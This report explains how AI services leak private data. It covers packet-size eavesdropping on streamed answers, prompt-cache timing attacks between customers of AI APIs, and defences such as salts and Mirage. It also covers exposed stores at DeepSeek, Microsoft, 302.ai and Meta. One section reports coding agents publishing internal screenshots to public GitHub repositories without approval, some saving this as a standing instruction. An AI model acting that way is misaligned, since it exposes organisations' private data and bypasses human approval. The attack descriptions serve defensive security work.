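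McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. All of McDonald and Bar Or's results predate these fixes. OpenAI added a field of random text to each piece of a streamed response, and Microsoft copied the design for the models it hosts on Azure. Mistral added a similar field under a different name. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November 2025. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, though McDonald and Bar Or suspect their reasons were unrelated to security.

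A provider's padding protects only the provider's own connection. In the clinic example, the answer reaches the receptionist over a second connection, from the software company. If the company's software forwards the text one token at a time, an eavesdropper on the clinic's Wi-Fi can see the length of every token, even if the provider padded the first connection. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in common tools for building chatbots. They examined seven types of deployment and found full protection only in the chat websites that large providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. A company that builds on someone else's model has to add its own padding or batching.

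Users can do less. Microsoft suggests they avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, choose providers that have added protections, or use a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server. A VPN hides the address of the AI service from the local network, but it does not necessarily change the sizes and timing of packets, and the VPN company can observe the traffic instead. Microsoft also suggests turning streaming off where a service allows it. The eavesdropper then sees only the total length of the answer and the time it took, but the user has to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it.

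## Leaks between customers through shared prompt caches

Timing can also leak information to an ordinary customer of the same AI service. Unlike a network eavesdropper, who must be on the path of the traffic, the customer needs only an account. The leak comes from the prompt cache, which stores partly finished work so that a model server can answer faster when two prompts begin the same way.

### What the cache holds

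When a language model processes a prompt, it calculates numbers called keys and values for every token, which it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. In the models behind today's chatbots, these numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it. Two prompts with the same first 1,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. A server that stores these numbers in a key-value cache can reuse them when another prompt begins with the same tokens, instead of calculating them again. The match has to start at the first token, so changing one word near the top prevents reuse of anything after it.

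*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how prompt caching works in vLLM, an open-source program for running models. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash of its tokens and the previous block's label. For a new prompt, it computes the labels in order and reuses stored blocks until it reaches a label that isn't in the cache. Caching saves enough computation that OpenAI charges up to 95% less for tokens it finds in the cache.

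If the labels depend only on the text, one customer's prompt can match another's. Suppose a law firm pastes a 2,000-token draft contract into an AI assistant. The other side in the negotiation also has the draft and wants to know whether anyone is running it through the same assistant. Say the server needs 100 milliseconds for any request, plus 0.2 milliseconds for each token it processes. It then takes 100 + 2,000 × 0.2 = 500 milliseconds to start answering a new 2,000-token prompt. If the cache already holds the first 1,900 tokens, the server processes only the remaining 100 and starts answering after 120 milliseconds. With a match of 1,000 tokens, it would start after 300 milliseconds, so the other side can also estimate from the delay how much of the text matched.

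The other side sends its copy of the draft, and the answer begins after 120 milliseconds. This short delay means that someone recently sent the same draft, and few people have it, which narrows down who sent it. The test works only once, because the other side's own request also puts the text in the cache.

### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked whether commercial services had this weakness. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers using their own accounts, so the tests involved no real customer's text. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they also timed completely new random prompts, collecting 250 timings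 of each kind.

Without a shared cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. The researchers compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over t of [F_repeat(t) − F_new(t)]

F_repeat(t) is the share of repeated prompts answered within time t, and F_new(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 40% of repeated prompts but only 10% of new ones are answered within 300 milliseconds, the gap is 0.3. With 250 response times for each kind of prompt, the probability of a gap of at least D arising by chance is roughly e^(−250 D²). For a gap of 0.3, that is about two in ten billion. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only when this probability was below one in a hundred million, and they used a stricter limit where they ran several tests.

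Researchers who tested 17 providers found prompt caches at eight. Seven shared a cache across all customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected only an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's chat model each shared a cache only within a single customer organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

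Such a strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but the test can miss a cache. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from timing, even though DeepSeek had announced it and reported cache matches in its replies. They used those reported matches to confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before publication.

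### How providers separate caches now

OpenAI now states in its documentation that organisations do not share caches, and that a request in one processing region cannot reuse a cache from another. Sun and Xiao checked the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks in October 2026 and found that all three companies limit each cache to an organisation, workspace or account. These are the companies' own descriptions, but the 2024 audit confirmed them for two chat models.

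This separation applies only between accounts. In the clinic example, the software company may serve hundreds of clinics through one account with the AI provider, which treats them all as a single customer. A user at one clinic could then test whether another clinic had sent a particular text. Sun and Xiao report that they and other researchers have found resellers that put their clients under one account in this way.

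OpenAI offers an optional cache key that a software company can use to keep its customers' cache use separate. The company attaches a different key to each customer's requests, which OpenAI recommends to help prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing". The provider can't separate the customers alone, because only the software company knows which requests belong to which customer.

### What an attacker has to guess

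A match requires the same text from the first token, including any hidden instructions the application puts before it. It usually requires the same model too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a separate cache for each model, according to its *prompt caching* guide. The text also has to be recent. For its newer models, OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes or, if the customer pays more, 12 hours. These models don't cache texts shorter than 1,024 tokens, so short texts are safer.

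Gu and colleagues also tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, but failed. They could not reliably detect a match that was just one token longer, and one wrong token ends the search. They also could not repeat a measurement to improve its accuracy, because each attempt put their own guess into the cache. The attack is harder still on OpenAI's newer models, where the system checks for matches only at certain points, such as the end of a message, so an attacker cannot tell when a guessed message is partly correct.

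The receptionist's referral letter is therefore fairly safe from a stranger, who would have to write the same letter. It is less safe from someone who already has a copy and wants to know whether the clinic used it. Standard forms are also at risk if only a few fields change and each has a short list of likely values. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tried a published attack on medical prompts that each combined one of 500 names with one of 500 conditions. The attack recovered both for 59.4% of prompts on a model with 14 billion parameters, but for none on a model with 1.8 billion, where the time differences were too small. The server was easy to attack because they let it handle only one request at a time.

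Many assistants add relevant documents to a user's question before sending it to the model, so the cache can also reveal what the question was about. Sun and Xiao built such an assistant from Wikipedia articles and tried to tell which of four passages it had retrieved first. They identified it correctly 85% to 97% of the time, depending on how busy the server was, compared with 25% for guessing. They assumed the attacker knew when the user had asked the question.

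A match shows that someone sent the text but doesn't identify the sender. False matches also matter more when the target text is rare, as with encrypted chats. Sun and Xiao calculate from their error rates that a positive result is at least 62% likely to be right if one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, but that this minimum falls to 14% if only one in 1,000 is.

### Separate caches, salts and delays

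Giving every customer a separate cache removes the leak between them. A provider can get the same effect in one physical cache by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the first label:

h_1 = H(s, block 1) and h_n = H(h_(n−1), block n)

Because every label depends on the one before it, two customers with different salts never get matching labels for the same text. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), Addagada argues that the known attacks all work because nothing in a label ties it to the customer who sent the text. When Addagada tested the parts of a proposed defence separately, the salt was the part that mattered. One variant adds the salt only after a shared template, which lets customers reuse the template but also lets others test which template someone used.

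Either form of separation costs speed when many customers send the same long opening, because the server has to process it again for each of them. Yan and Zhang had 64 customers share one opening on an 8-billion-parameter model and measured the time to the first token:

| Set-up | 8 requests a second | 16 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache, no defence | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
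| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |

Separate caches added almost no delay until the server neared its limit, when they more than tripled the wait. Gu and colleagues expect the performance loss to be modest in ordinary use, since different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings. If each organisation has its own cache, its users can still share the cached copy of the organisation's instructions, which are often the longest part their prompts have in common.

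The third defence keeps the cache shared and delays fast answers so that they take as long as slow ones. Customers lose the speed, but the provider still saves processing time. Sun and Xiao found that a customer with other requests in the queue can still detect a match, even if the provider perfectly disguises the timing of the matching request's answer. Model servers generally take requests in order, so when a match shortens one request, every request behind it starts earlier. In one test, a match of 1,024 tokens brought 16 later requests forward by 68 to 69 milliseconds each.

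Sun and Xiao measured how well an attacker could tell cached texts from uncached ones. Their measure, called the advantage, is the share of cached texts the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of uncached texts wrongly identified as cached. On a single vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, with recorded traffic from real users, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. It was lower in some larger set-ups, and they did not test any live commercial service. Random delays helped only when they were very long. Cutting the advantage to 0.1 took an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer.

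Sun and Xiao also prove that better delays alone cannot solve this, because any benefit a customer can notice from text that others sent carries information about that text. They advise providers to use a separate salt for each group of users that should not learn about the others.

### Mirage

Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, is an attempt to keep the benefit of sharing. All customers use the same cache, although the paper's subtitle includes the word "isolation". Mirage separates when an answer leaves the service from when the model produces it.

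Mirage relies on the fact that someone guessing a secret has to try many different endings after the same opening. For each opening marked as sensitive, it keeps a score for each customer that rises with every new ending they try. The first ending gets an answer at normal speed. A second soon afterwards pushes the score over the limit, and Mirage starts delaying answers. The score halves about every 138 seconds, so a customer who stops guessing eventually gets normal speed back.

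To set the delay, Mirage estimates how long a prompt of that length takes without the cache, and aims for a response time slower than about 97% of recent cases. It delays the whole answer by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens stay natural, and the processor handles other requests in the meantime. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a normal first request waited 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack waited 418 milliseconds. The best of three published attacks succeeded 92.4% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded more than 0.4% of the time against Mirage. Separate caches were about as effective, limiting attacks to a success rate of at most 1%, so the reason to choose Mirage over them is speed.

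Yan and Zhang prove a limit on what a delayed answer can reveal. Let δ be the statistical distance between the first-token times of matches and non-matches, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Under their assumptions, no test of one answer's timing can have an advantage above δ, and each delayed guess reveals at most δ bits of information. To recover a secret of H bits almost without error, an attacker then needs at least

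N + (H − N) / δ

guesses, where N is the number of guesses that Mirage lets through without delay, each counted as one bit. A secret with about a million equally likely values has 20 bits. With one free guess and δ = 0.06, the attacker needs at least 1 + 19/0.06, or about 318 guesses.

The proof rests on three assumptions. First, Mirage has identified the opening as sensitive, counted every guess against it and started delaying. Second, the gaps between later tokens give an observer no information beyond the arrival time of the first token. Third, the distance between matches and non-matches is no more than δ. The third assumption largely assumes that the delays work, which is what a customer would want to know. Yan and Zhang support it with a second bound, in which δ is at most the sum of 0.03, the error in Mirage's time estimates and the share of matches that arrive later than the target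 time. The last two quantities depend on the server and its traffic.

### How much Mirage leaks

Yan and Zhang estimate δ by training a classifier to separate delayed matches from real non-matches. Their formula is

δ ≈ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matches and the share of non-matches that the classifier recognises. The estimate is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for guessing, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier that recognises 56% of matches and 50% of non-matches has a balanced accuracy of 0.53, so the estimate is 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06.

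Yan and Zhang do report 0.06, but their 0.53 is a different measure, AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random match higher than a random non-match. AUC also runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, but the two measures can differ for the same classifier, so 0.06 is only a rough figure.

A more serious problem is that δ describes the best possible test, and any particular classifier may miss a pattern that a better one would find. Apart from sampling error, a measured value can only show that the leak is at least that large, while the proof requires a value that the leak never exceeds. Yan and Zhang acknowledge this, and their later tests illustrate it. They trained stronger classifiers, some of which used the gaps between tokens, either alone or with the time to the first token. The highest AUC was 0.58 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 on the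 14-billion-parameter one, where the best classifier used only the gaps. Converting 0.63 in the same rough way gives δ = 0.26, which lowers the minimum for the 20-bit secret from 318 guesses to about 74. Some of the increase in δ may come from the larger model rather than the better test.

The proof also covers only the timing of the guess itself. Sun and Xiao do not include Mirage in their list of defences, but Mirage delays only answers to prompts that begin with the suspicious opening. It leaves the server's queue unchanged, so a customer's unrelated requests would probably still finish early after a match.

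The undelayed first guess is most useful to an attacker who, like the other side in the contract example, has the full text and needs only one yes-or-no answer. A provider can set Mirage to delay that guess too, but every sensitive request on the 8-billion-parameter model then waits about 417 milliseconds instead of 150, including requests from customers who aren't guessing.

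## Chat logs and training files left open: DeepSeek, Microsoft and 302.ai

DeepSeek, Microsoft and 302.ai, a company that resells access to AI models, all left databases or storage folders open to the internet. Anyone who finds one can read the full text with little skill, whereas an attacker who studies packet sizes or cache timings usually recovers only a topic or a few details. Outside researchers found the data in each case, and much of what the public knows about these exposures comes from those researchers.

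### DeepSeek's log database

In January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention with its R1 model, the cloud security firm Wiz checked how well DeepSeek protected its systems. In a search that took minutes, Wiz found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that anyone could reach. Most hosted ordinary services, such as the chatbot and the instructions for developers, but two led to a database that accepted commands without a password.

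The database ran on ClickHouse, open-source software that companies often use to store and search logs. One table held more than a million log entries, which included users' chats in plain text, API keys (credentials that programs use to call a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz does not say how many chats or users were in the logs, and the number of entries does not show this because a server may write several entries for one request.

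Every visitor had full control of the database and could have changed or deleted its contents. Depending on the settings, a visitor might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. Wiz did not try this, for ethical reasons, so it is unclear how much more an intruder could have accessed.

DeepSeek should have required a login for the database and used a firewall to limit connections to its own machines. Companies also forget these basic controls on research dashboards. A firewall doesn't protect data that is open to a company's own staff, as it was at Meta.

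Encryption at rest would not have protected the chats, because the database returned data to anyone who queried it. DeepSeek would have had to encrypt the chats before writing them to the log and store the encryption keys elsewhere, or leave the text out of the log. Anyone who had copied an API key could keep using it after the database was closed, until DeepSeek or the key's owner cancelled it.

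Wiz writes that DeepSeek "promptly secured" the database after its report, but gives no times. The oldest entries were from 6 January, and Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz announced the exposure on a Wednesday, which was 29 January, so the exposed entries covered about three weeks at most. The database itself may have been open for less time, if DeepSeek opened it after 6 January, or for longer, if DeepSeek opened it earlier and deleted older entries.

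ClickHouse can record each query and the network address it came from, so DeepSeek may have been able to look for other visitors. But a visitor with full control could have deleted those records too. Wiz does not report whether DeepSeek checked.

Requiring a login does little to protect data if strangers can easily get one. 404 Media reported in early 2026 that an independent researcher had accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI. The app stored its data on Google's Firebase platform, whose default settings made it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, the app's maker fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it. The researcher found the same weakness in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested.

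### Microsoft's storage link

Unlike DeepSeek, Microsoft meant to publish some of its files. Its AI research division had a public repository of image-recognition models on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The repository included a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that this link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. These files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees on Microsoft Teams, the company's chat program.

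#### How a signed link works

The storage account itself was private, and an administrator who checked its settings would have seen nothing wrong. The access came from the link, which was a shared access signature, or SAS. To create one, an employee chooses which files the link covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. The employee can also limit it to certain network addresses. Software writes these choices into a short text m and signs the text with the storage account's secret key K:

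signature = HMAC(K, m)

HMAC is a hash function that takes a key as well as a text, so nobody can calculate the right signature without knowing K. The link contains both m and the signature. When someone opens it, Azure recalculates the signature from m and its own copy of K. If the two signatures match and the link has not expired, Azure allows whatever m permits.

If a link gives permission to read one file until 5 October 2021, Azure will refuse anyone who changes the year in the link to 2051, because the old signature doesn't match the new text. But anyone who has the unaltered link needs nothing else to use it, as Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* confirms, and Azure doesn't check their identity.

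Microsoft's link covered the entire account, was valid until 2051 and gave full control instead of read-only access. Anyone with the link could delete or overwrite files, including the models the public was downloading. These models were in a format that can run code when opened, so an intruder could have replaced one with a malicious copy and infected the computers of people who downloaded it from Microsoft's repository. Wiz does not report any sign that this happened.

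#### Why such links are hard to find and cancel

An employee's own browser signs the link, so Azure has no record that the link exists. The security company Trend Micro notes that administrators also can't use Azure's management tools to check when links expire. Usage logs can reveal a link, but only if someone uses it after the company has turned logging on.

Cancelling a link is also difficult. Azure accepts any unexpired link with a valid signature, so an administrator has to replace the key used to sign it, which cancels every other link signed with that key. A company that has lost track of its links can't know in advance what will stop working.

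Microsoft (2023) says in its account of the incident that customers can cancel links to one storage container without replacing the account's key. This requires a stored access policy, a set of rules on Azure's servers that a link can refer to. Deleting the policy immediately cancels its links, according to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*. However, the same page says that account SAS links, the type in this case, don't support these policies.

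#### Three years and a missed warning

The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it by thirty years. The expiry date had worked as intended, and the extension was presumably a quick way to restore the downloads and keep them available.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. The private files may have been open for almost three years. That is an upper limit, because Wiz doesn't say when the backups were added to the storage account or whether the original link gave the same access.

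Microsoft confirms that the link exposed the backups and Teams messages, and says the two employees had since left. It says the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It does not mention the 38-terabyte total or the passwords that Wiz found. The passwords may have stopped working when the employees left, but Microsoft does not explain why they posed no risk.

Microsoft regularly scans its public repositories for exposed credentials, and its scanner had already detected the link, but the company wrongly classed the warning as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause of that mistake. It also expanded the check that GitHub runs on new public code. This check already flagged links to sensitive content, such as private keys and disk images, and now also flags any link with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

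Microsoft also advises customers to make links expire within an hour and grant as few permissions as possible. An hour is sensible for a private transfer, but a public download page has to work for years. Wiz suggests links tied to an employee's identity, but these last at most seven days, which is also too short for a public page. Its other suggestion, a separate storage account for files meant for outsiders, fits this case better. A carelessly made link would then expose nothing private, although links should still be read-only to protect the models from tampering.

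Azure encrypts stored files by default, but this did not protect the backups because the link gave permission to read them. To protect them with encryption, the employees would have had to encrypt them before uploading them.

Microsoft also does not say whether anyone besides Wiz had opened the backups, or whether it had turned on usage logs, which cost extra. By default, Azure keeps summary statistics for up to 93 days, so in June 2023 they would have gone back only to March. A count of uses would have been little help, because members of the public used the same link to download the models.

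### 302.ai's chat archive

302.ai gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many other models through one service. Like the gateway in the clinic example, it handles prompts and answers in readable form. In October 2026, Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reported that the company had left an Azure storage container open to the public.

Cybernews researchers counted 17.6 million files, totalling 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the data by size, and Cybernews expects that much of this was trivial AI-generated material. The more sensitive part was a collection of over 144,000 chat logs, which recorded users' prompts, the models' replies, the time and the cost. Some included birth dates, home addresses and contact details, probably typed in by users. The files also included documents and more than 26,000 compressed archives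 of conversations, some with users' attachments.

Some of the people affected may never have heard of 302.ai. Cybernews found logs from a customer support chatbot belonging to a well-known maker of sex dolls. Its users would have had little reason to suspect that a company in Hong Kong was storing their conversations. A zero-retention agreement with the provider of the underlying model would not have protected them, because the exposed copies were in 302.ai's storage.

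302.ai has not publicly confirmed any of these findings. Cybernews asked for comment and had received no reply when it published. The container was closed after the researchers contacted the company, which suggests that someone there read their message. Cybernews says that 302.ai owned the container. It also says that the exposure was very probably an accident, but this is a guess. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* raises the possibility that an outside contractor may have been running the storage, which only the company can confirm.

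Cybernews discovered the files on 2 August 2026, reported them to 302.ai on 11 August and found them closed on 8 September. They may have stayed open for up to 37 days after the discovery, including the nine before Cybernews reported them. Nobody outside 302.ai knows how long they had been open before that. TechRadar credits the company with a "prompt response", but the dates don't confirm this, since the fix could have taken up to four weeks.

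The missing control was a restriction on public access. TechRadar also calls the storage "unencrypted", but that isn't in Cybernews's report and is probably wrong, because Azure encrypts stored data by default. As in Microsoft's case, that encryption would not have kept strangers out. Deleting old conversations would have reduced the damage.

Cybernews says it has no evidence that criminals downloaded the data. This is weak reassurance, because outside researchers normally can't see who else has accessed it. 302.ai could check its access logs if it had turned on logging before the exposure, but it hasn't said whether it did.

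### Screenshots posted by coding agents

Employees can also publish private data through their AI agents. On 29 September 2026 the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations. Images from one large manufacturer showed billing records for a utility company.

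The leaks began with ordinary requests from developers, who asked agents to change how a program looked and to show colleagues screenshots from before and after. GitHub let people attach images to a proposed change in a web browser, but the agents used a text-only tool that couldn't do this. Some agents therefore put the screenshots in a new public repository, where anyone could see them.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code on a copy of the game Minesweeper. Reviewers needed to see the images, but the private repository could hold only one file. The agent concluded that a public repository was the only solution, although it could have asked the developer to attach the images by hand. Glow considers this reasoning typical of the affected organisations.

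The agents had legitimate access to the screenshots, so encryption would not have stopped them. The missing control was a limit on what an agent may publish without a person's approval. Company security teams were also searching the wrong repositories, since in 93% of cases the images were in one under an employee's own username. Automatic scanners were little help because most search for text and can't read images.

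Glow, which sells security products, did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check its count. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Glow began contacting the organisations on 9 September. Glow has not said how it found and counted the images or whether anyone else had copied them, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026).

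GitHub had already added image attachments to its text-based tool on 1 September, which gives agents a safe way to share images, but they won't necessarily use it. At one software company, more than a dozen agents had saved the public method as a standard instruction in July and used it to post over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Such agents may keep publishing images until someone removes that instruction.

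## Training data visible to the whole company: Meta's employee-tracking programme

In June 2026, Meta found that anyone in the company with an ordinary work account could access recordings of employees' computer use. The recordings came from the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which Meta had started in April to collect training data for AI agents.

### What MCI recorded and why

MCI captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots from US employees' work computers, according to Fortune (2026). It ran only on listed apps and websites. Neowin reports that these included Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VSCode and Meta's internal assistant Metamate. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters in May that the list had more than 200 entries. They also found that MCI would record emails and direct messages from people outside the US if the recipient's computer ran the tool.

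Meta wanted the recordings for agents that operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and choosing the next click or key press. The simplest way to train such an agent is imitation. A recording becomes a series of pairs (s_t, a_t), where s_t is the screen at step t and a_t is what the person did next. Training adjusts the model to make the person's actions as probable as possible, by maximising

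sum over t of log p(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

The web has plenty of text but few such pairs. A manual may list choosing a country from a menu as a step, but it doesn't record the scrolling, the wrong click and the correction. Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that Meta told staff its models were good at coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In a leaked recording of a staff meeting, quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors Meta could hire for this.

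The formula also shows why this data is hard to make private. A model can't learn much from a click without a record of what the person clicked on. Useful training data therefore has to include some of what was on the screen, although a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the programme focused on how people interact with computers, not on what was on their screens.

### Promises and objections

Most US staff had to take part. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no opt-out on a company laptop. He also told staff the project had passed a privacy review. He later called the data "tightly controlled" and said it was kept in the same storage systems, under the same access controls, as Meta's other sensitive datasets.

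The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports that Meta promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews and to protect sensitive content. Turner quotes an assurance that content was "stripped out as much as is possible". Meta does not appear to have published how often its filters missed something or how long it kept the recordings.

Meta also said it would separate the data from information that identified employees, and that it therefore could not look up or delete one person's recordings. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because the recordings themselves can still contain names. A screenshot of an email, for example, usually shows its sender and recipient. Separating the data could also make it harder for Meta to tell an employee after a leak whether her recordings were affected.

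In May, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against MCI, partly because of "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". Meta made some concessions in early June. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) describes a memo that offered stronger privacy protections, exemptions for some staff and a button to pause recording for 30 minutes. An employee can press the button before opening a medical record, but it doesn't help when a message about a colleague's illness arrives unexpectedly.

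### The exposure in June

Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president who oversees AI research, later told staff that the company had discovered the problem on 18 June and addressed it within four hours. But the first fix failed, and Meta had to restrict access further, according to *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026).

Most employees seem to have learned of the exposure on Monday 22 June, when an engineer issued an internal security notice. WIRED reports that the notice described employee data as exposed in 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and searching very large tables of data. Paul and Singh, also of Reuters, reviewed internal documentation that listed full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and data about people and performance.

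The list also included unexplained "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)". If these ratings show how sensitive each record is, a curious colleague could have used them to find the most private records.

Meta announced a pause the same day. Rollet and Dixit (2026) broke the news in the Business Insider article *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes*. They report that Meta rated the incident SEV 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5. A source told Reuters that the tool was still recording that afternoon, and Meta said it needed time to stop the programme on every computer.

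Meta confirmed the exposure, and Business Insider, WIRED and Reuters all saw internal material about it. The number of people affected is much less clear. One data-processing job can create many tables, so 45,000 tables could hold recordings of a few hundred people or of most of the US workforce. Meta hasn't said when the tables became readable. The programme was about eight weeks old on 18 June, so they could have been open for at most that long before the discovery.

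Some later accounts go further than the evidence. Quartz (2026) lists personal tax and medical records among the exposed information, citing an employee. In the comment that Paul and Singh quote, the employee wrote only that they and thousands of others had opened such records on their work computers, and that Meta had promised to protect the data with "aggressive filtering". MCI may well have recorded some of these documents, but Ticong notes that nobody has confirmed they were in the exposed tables.

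### What caused it

On 22 June, Bosworth blamed misconfigured access control lists, which set out who may read each table. He gave a fuller account in an interview, released in July, with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that he said a researcher had processed some of the data and put the result in the wrong place inside the company. Bosworth said there had been no outside intrusion and that Meta did not suspect foul play.

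These two explanations are compatible. When a researcher processes a restricted table and saves the result as a new table, the copy may get the permissions of its location instead of the original's. The original can then stay limited to a handful of people, as Bosworth described it, while everyone can read the copy. Neither explanation shows how one researcher's mistake exposed 45,000 tables. A single permission setting that covered a group of tables could have exposed them all, but Meta hasn't said so.

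Some reports also mention unencrypted storage. This claim predates the exposure and comes from an employee who analysed MCI's log files using Anthropic's Claude. Paul and Sterling reported on 29 May that she had found MCI collecting web addresses and copied text and storing them unencrypted. Other employees repeated the analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss the details. In June, Reuters mentioned its earlier report of unencrypted storage without Meta's denial, which made the claim look more settled than it was.

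Even if the employee was right that encryption was missing, ordinary encryption at rest would not have prevented the exposure, as with DeepSeek's chat database. The system would have decrypted the tables for anyone with permission to read them.

### After the pause

Reports in June differed on whether MCI would return. Meta told WIRED that the pause was indefinite, but would not tell Reuters how long it would last. Kasriel told staff that Meta would restart the programme only when it was confident in its data protection. MCI was still suspended in mid-September, according to Mathur, but Meta had not cancelled it and indicated that any new version would be optional.

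Meta has also not explained how it used the recordings or said whether it will delete them. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, citing Business Insider, reports that in July a manager said Meta had not trained its latest models on the data, while Bosworth told a staff meeting that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if researchers had used the recordings only in experiments.

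### What "no indication" can mean

On 22 June, Meta said publicly that it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. The same day, Bosworth wrote to staff that Meta needed to "track down every data access and understand it", so the company hadn't finished checking when it made the statement.

Meta's statement also depends on the meaning of "improperly". An employee who opened a table out of curiosity did not bypass any control, because the system allowed it. Meta would have to decide whether that was improper, and if it decided it wasn't, its statement would still be true.

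A clean result would rule out improper access only if Meta's audit logs traced every read of every exposed table to a person, from the moment the table became readable. The logs would also have to record exports, because a company can't see who opens a copy on someone's laptop. Someone would then have to separate improper reads from the routine ones that research programs make all day. A list of the people approved for each project would help identify reads by anyone else.

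The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let q be the probability that a review would detect improper access if it had happened. By Bayes' rule,

odds of improper access after a clean review = odds before × (1 − q)

If the logs cover half of all reads and reviewers recognise one in five improper reads, the chance q of detecting a single improper read is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A review that finds nothing should then lower a 50% estimate of the likelihood of improper access only to about 47%. With complete logs and a careful review, q might be 0.95, and the estimate would fall to about 5%. These numbers are examples, since Meta has not published anything from which to estimate q.

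Bosworth's plan to trace every access suggests that Meta has at least some read logs, but the company hasn't said what they cover or how long it keeps them. He told staff that Meta would share its findings. The Next Web reported in July that the investigation was continuing, and news reports up to mid-September give no result.

An earlier case at the company, then called Facebook, shows that misuse can go unnoticed. Fortune (2018) reports that Facebook fired an engineer who had used his access to stalk women. He had boasted about it to a woman he hoped to date, and she shared his messages with a security researcher, who reported him. Before that report, Facebook might truthfully have said it had no indication of improper access. The case is too old to show how good Meta's monitoring is now.

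### Why activity recordings are hard to protect

A customer database usually keeps card numbers in one column, which an administrator can mask. In a recording of someone's work, a card number could appear in an email, a screenshot or a form. Even when a password appears as dots in the screen recording, the keystroke record contains the actual characters, as well as any sentences the employee deleted before sending a message.

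Filters can exclude anything typed into a password box and detect card numbers by their length and check digit. They are much worse at detecting a sentence about a colleague's divorce, or a password typed into a chat window by mistake.

Even a very good filter misses many secrets at this scale. If 10,000 employees each handle five secrets a day and the filter catches 99% of them, it misses 500 a day. After 20 working days, the training store contains 10,000 secrets, and nobody knows where they are.

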